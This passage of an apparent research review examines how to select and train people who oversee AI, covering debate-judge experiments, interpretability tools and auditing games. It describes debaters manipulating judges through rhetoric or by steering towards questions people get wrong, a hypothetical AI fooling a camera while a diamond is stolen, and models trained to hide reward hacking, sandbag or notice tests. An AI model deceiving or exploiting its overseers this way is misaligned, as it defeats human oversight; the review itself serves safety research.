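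The mainstream group did worst when they started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, keeping the right answer in only 40% of those sessions, compared with 61% for the sceptics. When the consultant was right and the judge was wrong, both groups usually changed their minds, 78% of the time in the mainstream group and 72% among the sceptics. The sceptics were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, though this may be chance, since the overall difference between the groups in how they responded to the two methods was not significant either. Still, these results show no sign that a correct general view of a subject makes a person hard to mislead.

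Belief is different from domain expertise. An epidemiologist might have known the answers to many of these questions, but Rahman and colleagues did not test epidemiologists as a group.

### Does experience of argument protect a judge?

Irving and Askell hoped that the ability to weigh arguments would carry over across subjects. People who have judged or taken part in many debates seem like good candidates for judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models write debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and each side spoke three times.

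In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments using anchoring (building the whole case around facts stated at the start), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length, and left the other side's words unchanged. Half the time, the technique supported the true accusation. The researchers kept only the versions that won over at least one of six AI judges and drove none away, so the results show what effective rhetoric can do, but not how often ordinary debates mislead people.

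Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit. In the fitted statistical model, the first speaker won 69.3% of verdicts when the technique was on their side and 52.0% when it was on their opponent's. The average shift towards the side with the technique is half that difference, or 8.6 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be from 3 to 14 points. The four techniques seemed to have similar effects, but there were too few judges to confirm the effect of any one technique.

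The debates without manipulation weaken this result, because the first speaker won 71% of verdicts in them, slightly more than the 67% when the first speaker used a manipulation technique. Only 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates, so the difference may be due to chance, but the evidence comes mainly from comparing manipulated debates with each other.

Participants also rated their experience of judging debates, taking part in debates, and solving mysteries, and their familiarity with the technique used in their debate. None of these helped them resist the manipulated argument. People who said they knew the technique were exactly as likely to side with that argument as people who did not. Those most familiar with detective stories identified the culprit 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those least familiar, but this difference was barely significant and was one of many comparisons.

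This is evidence against choosing judges by what they say about their experience. It is only weak evidence about domain expertise, because nobody can be an expert on an invented theft. Judging skill may still matter, since people who call themselves experienced may not be skilled. An employer would learn more from a record of correct verdicts, like the one Michael and colleagues kept for each judge.

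Noticing the manipulation may have helped people resist it. The 30% who identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more inclined to call it biased. They were also no better at finding the culprit. The manipulation supported the truth half the time, so people who distrusted it rejected correct conclusions as well as wrong ones. Judges who notice manipulation therefore still have to work out whether the claim it supports is true.

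People who based their verdict on physical evidence found the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of the difference came from one story, in which heel marks in a carpet revealed the thief, so the result is only weak support for teaching judges to rely on physical evidence. People who relied on it also sided with the manipulated argument as often as anyone else.

### Several judges

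If individual judges are hard to protect from persuasive but wrong arguments, a developer might rely on groups. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had judged the same debates and counted their verdicts as votes. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighted votes were right slightly more often, 45.8% of the time before and 65.3% after.

In a weighted vote, each judge reports how sure they are, and the answer with the most total confidence wins. In the simplest version, one judge who is 90% sure outvotes two who are each 40% sure of a different answer. The reported accuracy percentages are consistent with a total of 72 groups. In that case, the weighted vote would have been correct in 47 groups and the majority vote in 45, which is too small a difference to be a reason to prefer weighting.

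Both kinds of vote count each group once, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 57.6% for single judges. After the debate, the individual voters were right about 61% of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if three such people erred independently, their majority would be right 67% of the time, so shared mistakes probably reduced the gain from voting.

Weighting votes by confidence works only if people are more confident when they are right. Carro and colleagues found that they were. People reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in 28% of judgements, and three quarters of those were correct. But in Liu's manipulated debates, people who chose either of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, and more confident people were slightly more likely to have sided with the manipulated argument. Wen and colleagues also found that RLHF made evaluators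 more confident in wrong answers. A system that learns to make people confident could therefore exploit a weighted vote more easily than a simple majority.

Discussion did not help people judge more accurately. In one of Carro's experiments, two to four people discussed the debate for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In another, each person deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

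Carro and colleagues looked more closely at judges in the minority, but only on panels made up entirely of AI models. They instructed some models to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them read a debate and discuss it. The table shows how often a judge in the minority switched sides during the discussion.

| Panel | Correct minority judge gave in | Mistaken minority judge corrected the error |
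|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, but the reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges. When the rules required a unanimous verdict, more than half of the minority judges in three-model panels switched, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

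One explanation is that false arguments were more persuasive among like-minded judges. Another is that models told to hold a false belief followed that instruction more rigidly. The researchers also changed two things at once in the varied panels, using different models and giving them different demographic profiles. Human panels may not behave the same way. Still, the results give developers a reason to collect individual verdicts before any discussion, so that a correct minority is on record.

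### Rules that allow for mistaken judges

Some of these errors are better addressed by changing the rules than by choosing different judges. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round before they stop. If that prevented every mistake caused by stopping too early, accuracy in their debates would rise from 84% to about 89% with the same judges. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that ask the judge to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before choosing a winner, but they have not tested this.

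In UK AISI's 2025 post on systematic human error, Irving assumes that people answer some unknown fraction ε of questions wrongly. In his proposed debate, Alice tries to prove a claim and Bob tries to refute it. When the argument comes down to a question simple enough for a person, a person answers it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and rewrite their answers as he likes.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions and people answer at most ten of them wrongly, so ε is 1%. Alice claims a drug is safe, and a yes to any one of several questions would prove it. If the drug is dangerous, every yes is a human mistake. There are at most ten, so Bob can cancel them all and win, even though nobody knows where the mistakes are. If the drug is safe and eleven questions correctly get a yes, Bob can cancel only ten, and Alice wins.

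Under these rules, some true claims fail too. If Alice has only five correct answers in her favour, Bob cancels them and she loses. More true claims fail when judges are less reliable. If people might answer 5% of the questions wrongly, Alice needs 51 correct answers instead of 11. Selecting better judges therefore still matters, because it lets developers establish more true claims under the same rules.

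The value of ε also depends on which questions it covers. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, perhaps those involving very small probabilities. Debaters who have trained for a long time could steer nearly every argument towards that 1%, and the judges would then be wrong most of the time. Irving points out this problem himself. A developer can see which questions the trained debaters ask, but still has to find out how well people answer them.

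One proposed way to measure ε without ground truth is to compare the ordinary judges' answers with those of larger teams, which can sometimes be more accurate because they have more expertise and time. For example, if specialists checked 300 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes, the developer could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, because a judge with a 1% error rate would answer 300 questions without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The sample would have to come from questions that the trained debaters actually ask, and the specialists would have to be right.

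Under such an arrangement, newcomers could do most of the judging while experts checked a sample. The developer would still need experts, but far fewer. Another reply proposed raising ε, the allowance for human error, until the debates stop producing useful results, then lowering it a little. This needs no experts, but it sets ε by what is convenient, and the judges' true error rate could be higher.

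## What must a person learn to review an AI's internal representations?

An AI system can learn to persuade its judges through what it writes, so some reviewers look inside the model at its internal representations, the patterns of activity that encode what it is processing. These patterns are long lists of numbers, called activations, and no profession has trained people to read them.

### Reviewing one feature

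A feature is a direction or unit in an internal representation that responds to one identifiable thing. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few reusable parts. This training rewards accurate rebuilding, not readability (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). To work out afterwards what each part responds to, a person or an AI model looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly, proposes a label, and tests whether the label predicts activity on new text.

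In an invented example, a reviewer examines one feature of a model that gives medical advice. These passages activate it most strongly:

- "He took 8,000 mg of paracetamol in one evening."
- "A misplaced decimal point gave her ten times the prescribed morphine."
- "The toddler had swallowed the whole packet."

The reviewer proposes the label "drug overdose". She then uses it to predict which of five new passages will activate the feature, and compares her predictions with the feature's measured activity on a scale from 0 to 10.

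| New passage | Prediction from the label | Measured activity |
|---|---|---|
| The baby received an adult dose of codeine. | Active | 8.1 |
| Take one tablet with breakfast. | Inactive | 0.2 |
| The lorry was carrying twice its legal load. | Inactive | 7.4 |
| The clinic runs a course on preventing overdoses. | Active | 0.4 |
| The library closes early on Sundays. | Inactive | 0.0 |

The label fits three of the five passages. "An amount above a safe limit" would fit all five, but she thought of it after seeing the results, so she has to test it on fresh passages. Enough of those must activate the feature, because if it is inactive on 99% of ordinary text, someone who always predicts "inactive" will score about 99% on a random sample.

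A label can also predict well because it describes something that tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to, but such a label may fail on a different kind of text. Changing the feature and watching the model's behaviour is a stricter test. Šekrst and Geld describe how Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento". The reviewer in the invented example could activate her feature while the model reads an ordinary prescription and see whether the model starts to warn about the amount.

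This kind of test takes a lot of work for each prompt. It also isn't fully independent of the tools, because Lindsey and colleagues took their features from a stand-in network that imitates the original model.

### Subject, tools and nameless concepts

Reviewing the feature requires some knowledge of the subject. Someone who doesn't know that an adult dose of codeine is dangerous for a baby would make the wrong prediction for the first passage in the table, even with the correct label.

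The reviewer must also know the limits of her tools. The strongest examples may all come from one topic, a random sample makes bad labels look good, and the features may belong to a stand-in for the AI's own network. A statistician could know all this without knowing any medicine. The same lessons apply to medical, legal and chemical features, so an employer can teach them in one course.

Concepts that have no human name have to be learned differently. A feature might be active on certain passages from contracts, recipes and weather reports that no single phrase seems to describe. The reviewer might still learn to predict its activity by guessing, seeing the measured activity, and guessing again, much as people learn to recognise a face they couldn't describe. This practice is cheap because the employer can get the right answers by running the model, without an expert.

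If an AI model's concepts don't match those of any human field, no candidate will already be an expert on them. In the learning-curve model, everyone then starts near the bottom, so only their learning rates and ceilings matter. This is the main argument for choosing reviewers by trainability, and it depends on how much the AI's concepts differ from human ones. An employer could measure trainability by testing candidates on a feature that has no name, giving feedback on the first hundred passages and none on the next hundred.

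### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine what would happen if an AI's internal representations were very foreign to people. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People then judge which predictions look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the camera while a thief takes the diamond. To predict the false picture that the camera would then show, the system must in some sense know about the tampering. The researchers want to train it to answer truthfully when people ask whether the diamond is still there.

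They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and at least two methods of answering would get all of those right. The system might translate its own knowledge into human terms, for instance by tracking what is at every point in space and checking whether any point in the vault contains the diamond. Or it might answer with whatever a person watching the video would believe. The two methods agree until the system finds a way to fool the camera that no person would notice. A system that imitates a human viewer would then report that the diamond is safe.

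Evaluators who understood the world as well as the system does could label the hard cases correctly. Christiano and colleagues first consider having AI assistants help people do science until they catch up, but this might take far more computation than training the system did. They then consider using a method called imitative generalisation to have people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the video.

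### Imitative generalisation step by step

Christiano proposed the method, and Beth Barnes explained it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with an example about dog breeds. In a set of labelled photos, every husky is standing on snow. In a second, unlabelled set, some huskies are on grass. A network trained in the usual way may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a photo mean "husky", and then miss the huskies on grass. Imitative generalisation tries to prevent this as follows:

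1. Generate many candidate sets of instructions, z, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf".
2. Ask people how plausible each z seems before they look at the labelled photos, and train a model to predict their answers.
3. Ask people how likely a given label is for a given photo if z is true, and train a model to predict those answers too.
4. Search for the z with the highest value of log prior(z) + Σ log p(y | x, z). Here prior(z) is the plausibility from step 2, p(y | x, z) is the probability of label y for photo x from step 3, and the sum covers all the labelled photos.
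5. Give the winning instructions to people, have them label some of the new photos, and train a model to label the rest in the same way.

The snow rule and the wolf rule fit the labelled photos equally well, so people choose between them by how plausible each seemed beforehand. If they give the wolf rule a prior of 1 in 10 and the snow rule 1 in 1,000, they should still consider the wolf rule 100 times more likely after seeing the photos.

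An odd rule can still become the more probable one if it predicts better. Suppose another rule also has a prior of 1 in 1,000, but gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on some photos where the wolf rule gives 0.5. Each such photo raises the odd rule's probability relative to the wolf rule's by a factor of 1.8. Eight of them raise it by a factor of about 110, enough to overcome its hundredfold disadvantage. The method can therefore teach people concepts they would not have thought of.

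The choice of people affects both judgements that the method imitates. A dog breeder would reject the snow rule at once, but she might also give a very low prior to a true rule that contradicts what breeders believe. The method would then need more photos to outweigh her prior. To apply instructions to a photo, people mainly need to follow an unfamiliar rule accurately, and a quick learner might do that just as well as a breeder.

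Barnes doubts that written instructions of a reasonable length could convey everything a vision model knows, and it is even less clear how to help people understand instructions about protein folding. She suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then see which parts are active without understanding how each part works.

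Those notes might be wrong. For example, they could describe a snow detector as a husky detector and still fit the labelled photos perfectly. A careful reader could catch this error by noticing that ears, tail and coat contribute nothing to activating the supposed husky detector.

Barnes regards imitative generalisation as a research proposal rather than a finished algorithm, and nobody knows whether such notes could give people access to everything a network has learned. Some signs are encouraging. OpenAI researchers learned a lot about dog breeds by exploring Microscope, their collection of images showing what vision networks respond to. Chess grandmasters have since studied concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero.

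### What if the familiar concepts disappear?

Christiano and colleagues object that the most predictive model of the world might not include the concepts of diamonds or robbers. Someone who adopted it could predict every frame of the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the vault.

In their examples of such a mismatch, an AI system might represent the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, or predict the course of a society from principles that never mention individual people. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the system's internal processes don't resemble anything a person would call a concept.

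If people could study the system's model directly, its correspondence with familiar things might "click into place" within a few years. But Christiano and colleagues couldn't explain how people would know they had found the right correspondence. ARC, the research organisation that published the report, says the core difficulty is learning to map between the system's model and a person's.

The objection weakens the case for choosing reviewers by trainability alone. A quick learner might master the system's concepts, but the vault's owner is asking about a diamond, which is a human concept. Someone who knows both sets of concepts has to connect them. In a hospital, that person must know what kidney failure looks like and be able to predict the feature that precedes it.

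The 2021 report deliberately focuses on the worst case, and it leaves open whether this problem was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Since then, researchers have found many features in language models that correspond to recognisable concepts, people, places and grammatical patterns, which is some evidence against a complete mismatch. However, people can name only the features they recognise, so a list of named features would look familiar even if most of the model did not.

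### Do experts adapt to an unfamiliar structure?

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. When the positions came from real games with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others. His advantage came from recognising familiar patterns, not from a better general memory. With only three players, the study could have missed a small difference, and Gobet and Simon (1996) later found that stronger players keep a slight advantage on random positions.

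In *Expertise and Intelligent Thinking*, Frensch and Sternberg (1989) had bridge experts and novices play with changed rules. Renaming the suits affected both groups about equally. In another version, whoever played the lowest card led the next round, instead of whoever had won the last one. This hurt the experts more, probably because they plan several rounds ahead using the normal rule. They may still have played at least as well as the novices, and they did not have months to relearn the game.

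The bridge result is more worrying for feature review. An expert may be no better than anyone else on a completely unfamiliar feature, like the master with random positions, but her expertise could mislead her on one that is almost familiar. A pharmacist might find the label "drug overdose" so natural that she never thinks to test a passage about an overloaded lorry.

However, experts may recognise when an odd concept matters in their field. Suppose a feature is active on some patients' records for no obvious reason. After two days of practice, a newcomer predicts its activity correctly 90% of the time. A kidney specialist predicts it less accurately, but notices that most of these patients were taking the same two drugs and soon needed dialysis, which the hospital could not have learned from the newcomer's high score.

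The chess and bridge studies can't settle this point, because the players had to remember positions or play cards, not explain what an unfamiliar pattern meant. A better experiment would teach specialists and newcomers the same unnamed feature, then score both groups on predicting it and identifying its practical consequences.

### Can a list of words replace training?

Reviewers would have much less to learn if a tool could put activations into ordinary English. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed one called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how strongly an activation disposes the model to say each word in its vocabulary, now or later in the text:

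lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here h is the activation and J is a matrix that describes how small changes at that layer affect the model's final layer, on average, over a thousand texts. The function norm rescales its input, the matrix W produces a score for each word, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The reviewer sees the words with the highest scores.

In one test, a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and were free of pain. While the model was still processing the message, its top words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was a safe 1,000 mg, they included "safely" and "safe". People can understand these lists without special training.

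But the lists describe only a small part of the model's activations. A short list of these words never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, a measure of how much activations differ from one another. Yet this small part affected the model's answers more than the rest did in one experiment. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the word-related part of the model's representation with the same part from another item's representation, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder did so in only 5%.

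According to Anthropic, where the researchers work, the remainder still let the model speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar without the word-related part. A reviewer who reads only the word lists would therefore miss most of the processing behind these abilities, and could easily miss a concept that has no human name.

The lists also don't show how words are connected. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads, appears as two separate words, and "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear without the relationship between them. Some lists make no sense even to Gurnee and colleagues, who don't know whether these contain noise or concepts they fail to recognise.

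### Descriptions in full sentences

Other tools produce sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models in pairs. One model describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both learn to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and the pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance.

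That goal doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The models write English because they first learned from summaries of texts written by Claude and the training penalises the describing model for drifting too far from that style.

The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might mention a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

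Šekrst and Geld argue that successfully rebuilding an activation from its description shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that it explains what the activation does. A passport number similarly identifies a person without describing their character. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system, built by Slava Chalnev, that produced descriptions which picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev concluded that this result mostly confirmed that the rebuilding worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers that read the activations directly were better at sorting them into categories.

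A reviewer who uses these tools has to learn when to distrust their fluent output, though she may no longer have to learn a strange concept from scratch. A tool's stated confidence is little help with this. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that signs of uncertainty in an oracle's activations don't show up in its stated confidence.

### New words for a model's concepts

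Existing words may not suit some concepts, so *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, proposes inventing new ones. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to a model and trained only that word's internal representation, using examples of a concept such as flattery or short answers.

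Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model to define the word, and tested the definition by checking whether putting it in the model's instructions produced the same behaviour. Some definitions worked even though they seemed unrelated to the concept to a person. They call these "machine-only synonyms". A definition can therefore pass this test and still mislead a human reader.

Inventing a word for a strange concept avoids forcing it into the nearest familiar one. But people would still need training, because they would have to learn what the word means from examples.

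### Checking a translation

Claims about the input are the easiest to check. If a description mentions a king, anyone can look for one in the input text. Claims about what the model is planning or assuming need other evidence.

One way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description suggested that the model planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model switched to an ending such as "mouse" or "house".

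This is evidence that the activation influences the rhyme, and weaker evidence that the description was accurate. Šekrst and Geld note that in a similar experiment, the edit adds its own content, which the model may follow as it would an instruction.

The training data can provide more independent evidence. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Anyone can inspect those examples without relying on the descriptions.

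Reviewers can also change the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated whether the model suspected it was being tested. The descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the activation encoded only artificial wording or formatting. A reviewer could try to separate the two explanations by varying the formatting and the signs of a test independently.

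| Input | If the activation encodes suspicion of a test | If it encodes test-like formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Test-like formatting, strong signs of real use | Low activity | High activity |
| Ordinary formatting, strong signs of a test | High activity | Low activity |

The reviewer has to think of a rival explanation before designing such a comparison. For a medical concept, that will often take someone who knows medicine.

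Researchers can design some checks so that they know the answer in advance. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses fill-in-the-blank questions that require a particular intermediate concept, then looks for that concept in the translation.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model trained to have a hidden habit. It had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it and to conceal this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its word lists even for questions unrelated to those flaws, but never appeared for a comparison model without the habit.

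An employer could test candidates by mixing models like these, whose hidden habits are already known, with ordinary models and counting how many of the habits each candidate finds. A candidate who also reports hidden habits in the ordinary models is trusting the translation too much.

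## How well have experts and newcomers done at reading AI internals?

Few experiments have tested how well people work with an AI system's internals. Participants have ranged from chess grandmasters to anonymous crowd workers, but the experiments have rarely compared experts with newcomers directly.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) still reports that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from its network. A strong player's knowledge therefore applies to part of what the network represents. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not yet have and tried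 to teach people those concepts.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and several weaker ones, and recorded the network's activations after each move. They then searched for a direction v in those activations that satisfies

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every move t

Here z⁺(t) is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻(t) is the activation after t moves of a weaker one. The product measures how strongly a position expresses the concept. For example, if AlphaZero's plan is to gain space, a direction that tracks space should score higher along the preferred continuation. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something. Many directions can satisfy the inequality, so they looked for one with few non-zero components.

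To find advanced concepts, the researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained the student on some of the examples, tested it on others, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions. This teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

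A novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in the network's activations, once using grandmasters' games and once using AlphaZero's own. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The novelty filter compares games, not people's understanding, so a concept that grandmasters know but seldom get to use could still pass.

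Four of the world's best players, including current and former world champions, then took part. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzles were not labeled by concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
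|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. On average, they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the results vary so much between concepts that it should be at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

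It is less clear that the players learned the concepts. No control group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations, so practice might explain part of the gain. The players might also have realised that the answers were usually strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is less likely for players who routinely search for surprising ideas.

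The scores could also understate what the players learned. According to the study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments on the final puzzles and then chose another.

The preprint also describes a lesson that failed. AlphaZero was a pawn down but prioritized space and active pieces over winning the pawn back. The grandmaster solved one such puzzle before the lesson but missed the right move in another afterwards. The player rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because a rook move would let the opponent try to keep the extra material, but in AlphaZero's evaluation the rook would be badly placed. Like the bridge experts who struggled with a changed rule, the grandmaster may have relied on a habit that usually works.

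### What a novice group could have added

Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they expected the new concepts to be just beyond what such players knew. That is plausible, but the study included no weaker players, so nobody can tell how much chess knowledge the lessons required. A club player might not have seen why AlphaZero's continuations were good, or might have learned just as much because they had fewer habits to overcome.

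The size of the improvement did not depend on the player's rating. But all four players had ratings between 2600 and 2800, so we can infer almost nothing about ordinary players from this. Passing the teachability filter also doesn't show that a beginner could learn a concept from examples, because the student network could already play chess.

Adding beginners to the same test would not have been enough, because a beginner who went from 0 to 1 correct answers out of 12 might have failed to learn the concept or might have recognised it without being able to calculate the right move. It would be fairer to ask everyone which positions express the concept most strongly, because this requires less chess skill. Researchers have used a similar task with vision models.

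### Predicting what activates a vision model

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the activity of small parts of GoogLeNet, a 2014 network that recognises objects in photos. In the main version, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated one part of the network and nine that activated it least. The participant then chose which of two new photos would activate it strongly, and immediately learned the right answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

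In one experiment, ten experts were right 92% of the time when the example images were real photos and 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images, which a program had generated to activate that part of the network as strongly as possible.

Another experiment compared 10 experts with 13 laypeople and found no significant difference between them, though the researchers had expected the experts to do better. Both groups did better with real photos. The laypeople received simplified instructions, which called the images that strongly activated the network the "favorite images" of a "computer program".

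The experts knew this type of network, and most had also worked with or read about the synthetic images. They had no special knowledge of what the photos showed, and didn't need any, since almost everyone can recognise stripes, wheels and dogs. The result therefore suggests that people can do this task without technical training, but it can't show whether a cardiologist would predict a medical feature better than a proofreader.

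The groups were also small. Judging by the reported error margins, the experiment would have had only about an even chance of detecting a true gap of 6 percentage points in the condition with the most example photos.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave more than 1,900 crowd workers the same task, using 767 units from nine vision models. Workers had to get at least five practice questions right by their second attempt. They then answered 40 real questions, with feedback after each, and five very easy ones that checked their attention. When the examples were real photos, workers were right about 80% of the time on all nine models.

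This is lower than the 92% in the laboratory, even though GoogLeNet was one of the nine models. The crowd workers may have been less careful or less well briefed, but the two studies also sampled different units and photos.

Screening mattered, since Zimmermann and colleagues discarded about 38% of the responses for poor quality, not counting those they rejected only because the worker had taken part before. An employer who copies their method should expect to pay for many unusable answers. The screening removed people who were careless, too fast or too slow, but did not measure how quickly anyone learned. The 80% is also an average over whole sessions, so it can't show whether some workers improved faster than others.

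The researchers made the task as easy as they could by choosing the two new photos from opposite extremes of the unit's activity. When they used slightly less extreme photos for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply with real examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had learned to recognise the unit's strongest responses without understanding much of its other behaviour. A reviewer who scores well on extreme examples could therefore still misjudge most of the inputs a model receives in ordinary use.

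Human testing at this scale is expensive even with crowd workers. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that covering GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or about 12 cents per response. Current language models are far larger than GoogLeNet, so employers would have to choose which features people look at or let an AI system do most of the reading.

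### Searching for a planted objective

In some auditing games, people search a model for a planted behaviour without knowing where to look. For one such game, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. In UK AISI's sandbagging game, by contrast, auditors could not identify the sandbagging models when they had only black-box access, meaning they could read a model's output but not look inside it.

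The two games differed in behaviours, models and people as well as in access to the internals, so they cannot show whether the winning teams needed that access. Four teams are also too few to measure a success rate. At least three of the four would succeed 18% of the time if each team had a 40% chance of success, and at least one would fail 19% of the time even if each had a 95% chance.

To separate the effect of people's skill from that of their tools, researchers have to change one while holding the other constant. This is difficult with human auditors because they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and also trained the models not to confess. The investigator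 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each examination and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper AI that wrote many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper AI that prompted the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
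| Chat, plus a helper AI that wrote the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The investigator had the same underlying skill throughout, so the differences in results came from the tools. But access to a technique didn't help if the investigator used it badly. Without the helper AI, the three techniques that did best in the table scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat. The investigator never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available. If human auditors behave similarly, an employer who buys a new tool without teaching people how to use it may gain nothing.

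Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The models' training affected success about as much as the best tool did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. A human auditor's score would similarly mean little unless readers knew how hard the models were to audit.

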